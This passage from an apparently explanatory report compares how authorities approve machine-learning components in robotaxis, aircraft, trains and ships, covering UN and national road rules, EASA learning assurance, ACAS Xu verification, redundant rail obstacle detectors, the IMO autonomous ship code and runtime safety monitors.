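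The drawback is that two authorities can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. In September 2026 the UK gave the working group a list of mismatches in Regulation No 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions match no requirement. Where the instructions are missing, an authority has to devise its own check. A fixed test, by contrast, holds every manufacturer to the same standard, and outsiders can see who passed.

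A fixed test can be useful without proving that a car is safe. A robotaxi that hits a child dummy in a daylight test at 30 km/h should not get approval, however good its documents are. The UN texts are weak here because they leave even such simple cases to each assessor's judgement. Prescribed scenarios could serve as a minimum, and the safety case could cover everything they miss.

### National routes to the road

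The main markets have reached different stages:

| Route | Who decides before service | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 185 | An approval authority, whose decision other parties recognise | Parties can object until the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The approval authority of a member state | In force, with amendments from March 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The approval authority, then the government when it authorises self-driving | Detailed rules still in preparation |
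| United States | The manufacturer, and any state that requires a permit | No federal regulation specific to ADS; voluntary guidance under revision |
| China | National ministries, with limits on where vehicles may drive | Permits for selected models; a national rule that builds on the UN draft |

The EU's 2022 regulation keeps the minimum tests that the UN left out, including physical tests that the authority must conduct or witness. The European Commission says it asks for documents in addition to tests because automated driving is complex.

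The regulation covers vehicles that serve a set area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. At first, manufacturers could get approval only for small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking, a sensible first step because cars that park themselves move slowly.

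EU type approval also does not determine where a vehicle may operate. In Germany, for example, a driverless service needs approval for its operating area. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation No 185 to its type-approval rules soon. The Commission will then have to decide how far the tests it prescribes still apply to a vehicle that a non-EU authority has approved under the UN rules.

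The UK separates approval of the vehicle from permission to let it drive itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test, which assesses whether it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government sets safety principles, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator.

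In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements at the approval stage. When the article appeared in July 2026, the UK still had to write the secondary legislation for approval, authorisation and licensing. The Act settles who will be responsible, but developers cannot yet tell from it what evidence will be enough.

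China helped draft the Global Technical Regulation. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that China's national rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). While that rule is pending, the government has approved selected models for selected roads. In December 2025 it cleared two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for up to 80 km/h in Beijing. These narrow permits limit the harm from a wrong decision, although a car that works well in a traffic jam may not be ready for a faster road.

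### Self-certification and the Cybercab

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Federal law requires these standards to be objective, so they contain exact tests. None of these tests covers an ADS's ability to recognise a pedestrian. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a robotaxi without giving the federal government any evidence of how well it drives.

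Tesla designed the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, without a steering wheel or pedals. Under type approval, an authority would have examined the design and the safety case before the first sale. The United States requires no such federal approval, and the government opened an inquiry into the Cybercab in September 2026. Federal investigators can demand documents and test results. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect, but an inquiry alone does not establish either.

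A manufacturer whose design cannot meet a standard, such as one that assumes a brake pedal, can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The exemption process lets the agency examine a design in advance, which self-certification does not.

Self-certification is faster because a company can improve its car without waiting for an official who may know less about it than the company's own engineers. But the public may be sharing the road with the car before anyone outside the company has studied the evidence. Investigators will have better data after a crash than an assessor had beforehand, but only because the crash produced it.

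In the United States, some approval happens at state level. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, and another state agency regulates passenger services. California's 2018 deployment rules required the manufacturer to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. A state permit can thus rest largely on the manufacturer's own assurance, but the state can withdraw it. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

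According to Sidley, a bill from February 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would change this division of labour by expanding NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replacing differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and driverless deployment, and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027. It asked separately whether the UN text conflicts with US standards, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy that text into its own regulations. Manufacturers that sell abroad may still follow it.

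### How a company decides to release

Under every legal route, the company first has to decide for itself whether its system is ready. In 2020, Waymo published its method for making this decision. Waymo reviews the hardware, the driving behaviour of the automated driving system (ADS) and the way people run the fleet, and it makes the decision for a particular operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Evidence from Phoenix may not be enough for San Francisco, which has steep hills and fog.

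The review uses several kinds of evidence. In collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its system with its reference driver, NIEON. Engineers also analyse hazards, check cybersecurity, study problems found on the road, and simulate large amounts of ordinary driving to estimate how often the car would crash. In 2025, Waymo published another paper setting out criteria for approving each new software release.

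These papers show which topics a release decision should cover, but outsiders cannot reproduce the decision because Waymo has not published the full results or a pass mark for each criterion. Unless each criterion has its own minimum, a strong result on one could offset a weak result on another. An assessor would want to know which criteria can block a release outright, and whether managers have ever approved a release over the objections of people who wanted to delay it.

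Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe shows the danger of leaving approval to the developer. The delay may have looked like a reasonable compromise to a team trying to make test drives smoother. A reviewer with no stake in a smooth ride might have asked what would happen if the human operator looked away during that second. An independent auditor can raise such questions earlier if they see the design decision and understand its effects.

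### Whether an authority can judge a safety case

Reviewing a safety case takes more skill than recording whether a car stopped before hitting a test dummy. For example, an assessor who saw only SMIRK's average miss rate would have accepted the system.

An authority can find SMIRK's weakness with road workers only if its assessors know that averages can hide differences between types of pedestrian and can get the counts for each type.

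Manufacturers have understandable reasons to resist full access, since test data can reveal a system's weaknesses and how it works. They can also argue that an authority can notice a missing hazard or an unsupported claim without repeating their engineering. This is true of omissions, but the authority may not notice a limit that is too lax or an average that is too broad in a complete and well-written document.

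Mutual recognition makes one authority's mistake more serious because other authorities accept its approvals. Suppose a safety case has a serious gap that each authority has a 20% chance of overlooking. A manufacturer that could apply to five authorities in turn would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that approved the vehicle, if their judgements were independent. EU law reduces this risk by allowing only one application for a given type of vehicle.

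At the UN working party's January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on the competence of authorities would also apply to a country that only accepts another's approval. The UK replied that they would bind only the authority that grants the approval. This is practical, since a small country could hardly maintain its own team of experts to recheck every foreign approval. But its road users then depend on the expertise of an authority that is accountable to another country's public. Australia, for instance, belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals.

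In a current argument over driver assistance, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an EU committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on one national decision. The vote on Tesla's system may take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The system is not an automated driving system (ADS), because a human driver has to supervise it. The objection would be stronger for a driverless car, because nobody on board could make up for an assessor's mistake.

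Dividing the work among several companies can make access harder. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether a supplier could get approval for an ADS as a separate unit that several car makers could then install. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid repeating the same audit for each vehicle. The paper also warns that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility might become unclear. The braking distance, the camera's position and the driving software affect one another, so an assessor who sees only the software cannot judge whether the vehicle will stop in time. The paper therefore suggests validating the system in actual vehicles.

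If an approval authority had to publish which of a manufacturer's claims it tested and why it accepted the rest, other authorities could notice a weak assessment without repeating all of it. The manufacturer could still keep its source code and raw recordings confidential. For the most serious hazards, authorities could also ask a second team to review the evidence before they grant approval.

### The Dutch proposal and the next revision

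In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an audited AI management system that would operate alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the general AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and would cover how the company monitors a model on the road.

Such an audit could have prevented SMIRK's problem with road workers if an auditor had noticed that the development data contained none. This kind of audit would also work for an end-to-end model.

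The proposal is less convincing as a way to avoid new approvals for model updates, because a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still produce a worse detector when it retrains. An audit of the process would therefore need to be combined with tests of each important new version. The audit would also overlap with the safety management system, which must already cover development, testing and changes. Adding a few questions about AI to the existing audit of that system might achieve most of the benefit with less paperwork.

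The UN working group is due to begin a second phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, which it must agree by consensus. Its list of topics includes remote assistance, the description of ODDs, safety cases, end-to-end models and mutual recognition of safety management systems. It may also revisit the definition of a road user. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that a group called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition, and that some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

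Authorities will compare how they apply the rules in a separate series of workshops that runs until November 2028. Over the summer, the drafters worked through nearly 60 change requests for the guidance document. They have since sent it to the UN vehicle forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of November papers, and are seeking its adoption in March 2027. If Regulation No 185 enters into force at the end of January, the first manufacturers will be able to apply for approval before the forum has settled how authorities should interpret the regulation.

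## Approval of learned components in aircraft, trains and ships

Aviation authorities base the amount of evidence they require for software on the consequences of its failure. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure, which could destroy the aircraft, must occur on average less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour). The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which considerably increases the crew's workload but leaves them able to cope.

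Software gets a design assurance level, from A for catastrophic consequences of failure to E for none, because engineers have no good way to calculate the probability of a programming mistake. A learned component fits this scheme badly because it makes errors at some rate even when its code contains no mistakes. An assessor therefore has to examine both the development process and the error rate.

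### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also classifies AI by how the work is divided between the system and the human user. EASA (2026) lists four levels in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without influencing decisions | Sorting flight data in the background |
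| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Suggesting a cruise altitude |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that chooses its own landing site |

A low level of AI can still be dangerous. A pilot has time to reject a poor suggestion for a cruise altitude, but may have only a second or two to reject a false warning just before touchdown.

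EASA therefore applies a separate limit based on danger. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA will at first accept only learned components that are below assurance levels A and B and trained offline by supervised learning. A manufacturer also cannot claim a lower level for a neural network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

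### Learning assurance step by step

Learning assurance is EASA's method for finding and correcting errors in how engineers train a component. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it adds a second V to the conventional engineering V-model to form a W. The upper V covers the design and verification of the whole system, and the lower V covers data and training.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* includes a use case on visual landing guidance, in which a neural network finds the runway in camera images.

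Engineers first write requirements that specify how accurately the network must locate the runway's corners and which conditions it must handle during an approach, such as the angle of descent, the distance from the runway, the light and the weather. They then divide the work between the network and ordinary software.

Data management comes next. As in AMLAS, the team keeps separate data sets and checks their labels and coverage. It also records the origin of every image, because if all the wet runways in the collection come from one airport, the network might learn to recognise that airport rather than wet runways.

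During training, the team records the architecture, the settings and the version of every tool, so that it can trace the final network back to its data. An applicant that wants credit for the training process also has to qualify the training software. EASA prefers applicants to rely on tests of the finished network instead.

The team then verifies the trained model on previously unused data. EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. If the network fails to find the runway in 10 of 10,000 independent test images, its observed error rate is 0.1%, and its true rate is below about 0.17% with 95% confidence. The 0.17% limit does not hold if the images come from only 20 landings, because misses in successive frames are not independent and 20 landings are a small sample.

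Statistics also help explain the limit on assurance levels. If a missed runway counts as a major failure and the aircraft lands once per flight hour, engineers would need about 300,000 independent landings without a miss to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. For a catastrophic failure, they would need three billion. They need fewer landings if other sensors or a pilot can check the result independently.

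The second downward stroke of the W starts with implementation. As in the last stage of AMLAS, engineers repeat the tests on the final hardware to show that moving the network to that hardware has not degraded its behaviour.

As the last step before conventional verification of the whole system, engineers independently verify the data and the learning process. They recheck whether the data sets were complete, whether the team kept them separate, and whether the test results still support the requirements.

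### The European rules in late 2026

Applicants do not yet have a finished set of rules to follow. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* divides the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and changes to the rules for each branch of aviation. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

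Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, up to Level 2. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026. It will apply the general framework to individual branches such as aircraft design and air traffic control, but it had not been published by September.

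The concept paper on which the rules are based now covers more than they do. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper in June and took comments until 12 August. This version adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It is still draft guidance, so a company that wants to fly without a pilot cannot yet rely on it for approval.

Until the rules are final, authorities write special conditions for individual projects. In December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation agency announced one that covers neural networks and machine learning (Anac, 2025). It arose from the certification of an Embraer aircraft system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of the runway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had named this kind of system as the likely first AI application in Europe, followed by traffic detection.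 AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reports that EASA approved the warning system for the E2 in July 2026, and attributes the warnings to "predictive algorithms". The pilot still decides whether to brake harder or abandon the landing.

### ED-324 and the American approach

Aircraft makers want one standard for learned components that both European and American authorities accept, like the one that exists for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an engineering association, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

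SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a draft standard for machine learning in aviation. The first issue covers only supervised models that do not learn in service, at assurance level C or below, and excludes information security and human factors. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee drafting the standard hoped to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents with use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in 2027.

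Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard might come too late for its rules. That worry was reasonable, since the standard was still unpublished when the comment period on NPA 2025-07 ended, and commenters could not compare the two.

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network and covers the network they install in too little detail. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the ODD, and to supply evidence for each one.

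The committee's presentation describes an installed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These descriptions can conflict, because a runway detector that misses one runway in a thousand can meet its threshold and still be wrong on a particular approach. An authority needs both the FAA's list, which makes that error rate visible, and a process audit, which is better for finding out why the training data lacked a certain kind of runway.

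The FAA has so far considered AI one application at a time. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. Under the agency's incremental strategy, the FAA and a company use an "issue paper" to agree on what evidence will be enough for a single product.

Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruise altitude. Collins chose this task, which conventional software could already do, to test the route to certification. The company described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a Collins engineer says the work with the FAA took more than a year. The function has assurance level D, the lowest level for functions whose failure could affect safety.

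This caution limits the harm from early mistakes, but an authority that assesses a network for recommending altitudes learns little about a camera system that has to find another aircraft. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS, according to Evans. All three depend on far more varied input than recommending a cruise altitude does.

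### ACAS Xu and the limits of proof

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, is a rare case in which engineers could compare a learned component with a complete specification. The system advises a drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or declares it "clear of conflict". The original design looks up a penalty for each option in a table and chooses the option with the lowest. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advice.

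That table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values. A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of separation, and needed less than three megabytes.

Testing a finite number of encounters leaves gaps between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead looked for proofs that cover every input in a region. Each network they checked has 300 units that output max(0, x), so each unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its input on unchanged (on). Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and a solver can check whether any input leads to forbidden advice. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations,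 or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids listing them all by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

The results differed from one property to another:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advice | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
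| In that situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |

A counterexample gives engineers the exact speeds, angles and distance at which the network breaks the rule. A proof is stronger evidence than any number of passed tests, but only for the stated property and input region. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

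None of these properties rules out a collision between two aircraft. Whether they collide depends on a series of decisions, because each turn changes the geometry from which the network calculates its next advice. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the full sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flew straight, but still found encounters that ended in a collision.

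Their finding concerns an early research prototype, but the ACAS Xu standard that industry published in 2020 uses tables. Airbus and other partners have since proposed a hybrid that keeps the original table wherever engineers cannot prove that the network's output matches it. A runway or pedestrian detector cannot use this approach, because a single camera frame can have six million inputs, compared with seven for ACAS Xu, and nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible image.

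### Why the rail standards do not cover obstacle detection

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s without learned components. Barriers, platform doors and sensors keep people off the track, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. On an open line, a train can meet a fallen tree, a cow or a car stuck on a level crossing, so a train with nobody in the cab needs a system to detect such obstacles.

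Europe's rail standards, often called the EN 5012x family, were written for conventional systems. EN 50126 covers the management of reliability and safety, and EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling. EN 50128 covered software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. Engineers assign a safety integrity level to each function, and at level 4, the highest, they may accept between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour.

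The railway standards tell engineers how to turn a written requirement into software, but for a requirement such as "detect obstacles", the training images define most of what the software should recognise. EN 50128 mentioned AI only as a way to correct faults, and advised against it at every safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The railway standards also have no counterpart to ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken.

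A further gap concerns the human driver. Rail engineers rarely had to specify how well a driver sees, because signals and fences provide most of the protection. A freight train at 80 km/h that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs

22.2²/(2 × 0.5) ≈ 490 metres

to stop, even without any delay. In a high-definition image with a 60-degree field of view, a person at that distance is about six pixels tall. Drivers often cannot stop in time either, so a detector that always could would be far better than the person it replaces. An authority that asks only for equal performance first has to measure how reliably drivers notice a person, a branch or a cow at each distance.

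### Certifying everything except the detector

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte, 2022) argues that conventional software can still enforce signals and speed limits on a driverless train, and that engineers can certify this software under the existing standards. The learned detector only has to report whether the track is clear. If it reports an obstacle, the conventional controller brakes. The paper proposes assessing the detector under UL 4600, the standard for safety cases of autonomous products, and concludes that freight and metro trains of this design could be certified.

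The argument works better for trains than for cars because a train cannot steer. A car's software has to predict what a pedestrian will do and choose a path, whereas a train can only slow down, stop or sound its horn. A train under signal protection is also usually safe when it is standing still, except during a fire in a tunnel.

The detector still has to be good enough, and redundancy is meant to ensure this. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) combine three independent modules, each with two detection channels. GoA 4 is the grade of automation at which a train runs without staff. They calculate that the rate of dangerous failures can become acceptable for slow freight trains under certain assumptions.

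Simple numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 100, and a module misses an obstacle only if both of its channels do. If all misses are independent, one module misses 1 in 10,000. The train continues only when all three modules report a clear track, so the chance of a miss is

(0.01²)³ = 10⁻¹².

If the train meets an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, it would fail to detect one only once in 10¹⁵ hours.

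If heavy snow hides the obstacle from every sensor in one encounter in 10,000, the chance of a miss rises to about 10⁻⁴, and adding a fourth module would not reduce it. The train would miss an obstacle once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). EU rail rules from 2015 use 10⁻⁷ as a limit for technical failures that could kill a very small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ for those that could kill many. This detector would barely meet the first limit and exceed the second a hundredfold. Whether the detector is acceptable therefore depends partly on whether the obstacle is a hiker or a lorry that could derail the train.

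To support the stricter limit, engineers would have to show that all modules fail together in no more than one encounter in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million independent encounters without a joint failure. Using different types of sensor makes joint failures less likely, but engineers need tests in snow, fog and low sun to find out by how much.

Redundancy also multiplies false alarms. If each of the six channels falsely detects an obstacle once every 1,000 hours and any detection stops the train, the train will stop needlessly about once per week of continuous running. A freight operator might tolerate that on a quiet branch line, but on a busy main line each stop would delay other trains.

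### What safe.trAIn produced

The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, ran from 2022 to 2024 and studied driverless regional passenger trains. The partners wanted to connect the development of a learned obstacle detector with the evidence that rail assessors expect. *Toward a Safe MLOps Process* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) proposed a development cycle that combines system engineering, training and safety work, so that a new version of the detector leads to new safety evidence.

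Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) use the train as a case study in *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns*. Their safety argument starts from known weaknesses of learned components, such as wrong labels, gaps in the data and sensitivity to small changes in an image. For each weakness, engineers define a requirement they can check, take steps to reduce the problem and measure what remains. For dirt on the lens, for example, they might require the detector to find at least 98% as many people in artificially soiled images as in clean ones.

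An assessor can follow this kind of argument more easily than a single accuracy figure, because each piece of evidence addresses a specific concern. Its main limitation is that it covers only the weaknesses someone thought of. The measurements also do not give a rate of dangerous failures per hour, so engineers need a separate calculation to relate them to a rail safety target.

The project produced methods, prototypes and a worked safety argument, but it did not bring a driverless regional train into service. A shortage of data also remains a problem. OSDaR23, a public German rail dataset, combines camera, infrared, lidar and radar recordings but contains only 45 sequences. These are enough to compare methods, but far too few to estimate how often a detector misses a person on the track.

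### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has developed a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code). It is aimed at cargo ships and sets goals that a ship must achieve rather than prescribing detailed designs. The operator describes how the ship will work and defines an operational envelope, similar to the ODD of a road vehicle. A risk assessment must then cover the ship, its connections and any remote control centre.

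If the ship leaves its operational envelope or loses a necessary function, it must reach a fallback state. This may mean holding its position, anchoring or proceeding slowly to a safer area, because stopping in a busy channel could cause a collision. A human master remains responsible whatever the degree of automation, but need not always be on board.

The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships is not yet binding under international law. In 2025, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee scheduled a voluntary code for May 2026, followed by a period for gathering experience, and a mandatory code to be adopted by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032. A shipowner must follow the voluntary code only if the country where the ship is registered requires it. Existing conventions on safety at sea still apply, and authorities approve trials ship by ship.

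The collision regulations, which are among those conventions, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", a phrase written with sailors in mind. A learned detector that finds small boats in camera images could support a lookout, but governments have to decide whether cameras and microphones can replace a human one. The MASS Code sets no limit on how often the detector may miss a boat, so the company has to propose a figure and defend it, as under the UN rules for cars.

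### Testing how a ship avoids collisions

Many ship scenarios start with the distance at which two vessels would pass if neither changed course, called the closest point of approach. Suppose a ship sails north at 12 knots. Another ship is 3 nautical miles to the east and 3.5 to the north, sailing west at the same speed. With r as the position of the other ship and v as its velocity relative to the first, the time to the closest point is

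t = −(r · v)/|v|² = 78/288 hours ≈ 16 minutes.

The two ships would pass about 0.35 nautical miles (650 metres) apart. The other ship is on the first ship's starboard (right) side, so the first ship has to give way under the collision regulations. If it turned 30 degrees to starboard at once, it would pass about 1.5 nautical miles behind the other ship.

A computer can check whether a ship kept a minimum distance, but other rules are harder to express. The regulations require action in "ample time" and good seamanship, which testers have to turn into numbers, such as a turn of at least 20 degrees no later than ten minutes before the ships are closest. Two laboratories could choose different values and disagree about whether the same ship passed.

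Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022) developed a way to automate this in *Automatic Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Ships Using Gaussian Processes and Temporal Logic*. They wrote requirements for safe distance, completion of the voyage and the collision regulations as temporal logic formulas. Each simulated run gets a score for the margin by which the ship met or missed them. If the required minimum distance is 0.5 nautical miles, the ship above scores −0.15 without a turn and about +1.0 with it.

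A statistical model estimates the scores of encounters that have not yet been simulated and how uncertain each estimate is. The software then simulates the encounters that look most dangerous or most uncertain. It stops when it finds a violation or when the estimates are certain enough across the entire range of parameters. In a case study on a small, fast vessel, the method found failures that testers would have had trouble finding by hand. That certainty depends on the statistical model, though. If a collision occurs only within a very narrow range of speeds, the model may predict that the range is safe because the encounters on either side of it went well.

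Researchers also share standard encounters, such as the Imazu problem, a set of 22 in which a ship meets one, two or three others. With several ships, the rules for one pair can conflict with the rules for another. For example, a ship may have to keep its course for the vessel on its left while giving way to the one on its right. These encounters test a collision avoidance system's decisions well, but they usually supply exact positions, so they don't test whether its camera and radar would detect a vessel such as a wooden fishing boat.

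### The modes compared

The four branches of transport differ in what they demand and in how much help the surroundings give:

| | Road | Aviation | Rail | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | EU indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure that could kill many, 10⁻⁷ for very few | No figure in the code |
| Surroundings | Open to pedestrians, cyclists and untrained behaviour | Trained pilots; controllers separate much of the traffic | Signals separate trains; people can reach open track | Few vessels at sea, crowded harbours and channels |
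| Shared scenarios | Several large libraries | Encounter models built from radar records | A few small public datasets | Standard encounters and recorded ship positions |
| Learned components in use | Robotaxis without a driver | Mainly advice to pilots, at level C or below | Trials on open lines | Trials and support for the crew |

Aircraft designers traditionally assume about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each allows a total of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. This is the same number as the EU's figure for road vehicles, although the aviation figure measures destroyed aircraft rather than deaths. Rail engineers also apply their limits to single functions, so these numbers alone are not enough to compare a train's obstacle detector with a whole robotaxi.

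Some learned components are easier to test because they operate in controlled surroundings. A runway has standard markings and a known position, and a train's detector needs to monitor only the track and its edges. But controlled surroundings also help conventional methods work well, so a new component has to match a very good record. Aviation and rail authorities can refuse to approve the component without stopping the service, because pilots and drivers already do the job.

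Aviation has the best basis for shared collision scenarios. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models of aircraft encounters from large amounts of radar data, and researchers used such models to develop collision avoidance systems. The models include how often different encounters occur, information that many road libraries lack. But models of aircraft tracks do not include camera images, so a company developing visual detection still has to collect its own. Data on ships is also incomplete, because position reports show how large vessels move but many small boats do not transmit them.

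Road vehicles have the least controlled surroundings and give learned components the most authority, but this does not mean that the evidence for those components is stronger. A US manufacturer can deploy a robotaxi without federal approval of its driving software, while an aircraft maker needs approval before it sells even a tool that suggests altitudes. A car can also often limit the harm from a doubtful detection by slowing down or stopping, which an aircraft on its final approach cannot do.

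## Monitors that check a learned component while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a learned component during operation and can trigger a safe response. It calculates a score from the component's input, internal values or output, or from other sensors' data, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. In a car, an alarm may lower the top speed, hand control to simpler software or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state used when the system cannot continue.

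### The Simplex architecture

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture to test complex new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler, verified one, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what the learned controller may do, without trying to verify it completely.

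The switch has to happen while the fallback can still prevent harm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore treats the states from which the fallback can recover as the main constraint on a switching rule. If the fallback only brakes, the monitor can calculate

margin = d − vt − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to an obstacle, v the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With the values from the earlier van scenario (50 km/h, 0.3 seconds and 8 m/s²), the car needs 16.2 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the margin is 13.8 metres and will disappear in one second. A monitor that looks half a second ahead would start braking at about 23 metres. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose combining such predictions with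 checks of the present and the recent past, but they had tested only checks of the present.

In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out a version of this architecture. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the draft's main requirements. At every operating point, the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or rule out operation there. The monitor, switch and recovery function all need the assurance level that the guarded function would otherwise have needed. In one example, a cargo drone ends its flight if a monitor detects that it has left its permitted area.

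Perception is harder to monitor. The drone's monitor needs only a position, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector must determine whether the detector has missed someone, which is almost the same problem as detecting pedestrians. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (published in a journal in 2025) that a laser can measure the distance to an object but cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle. A car that stopped for every object would be of little use. The usual fallbacks also have weaknesses, since a human may take control too late and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

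### A verified detector as the monitor

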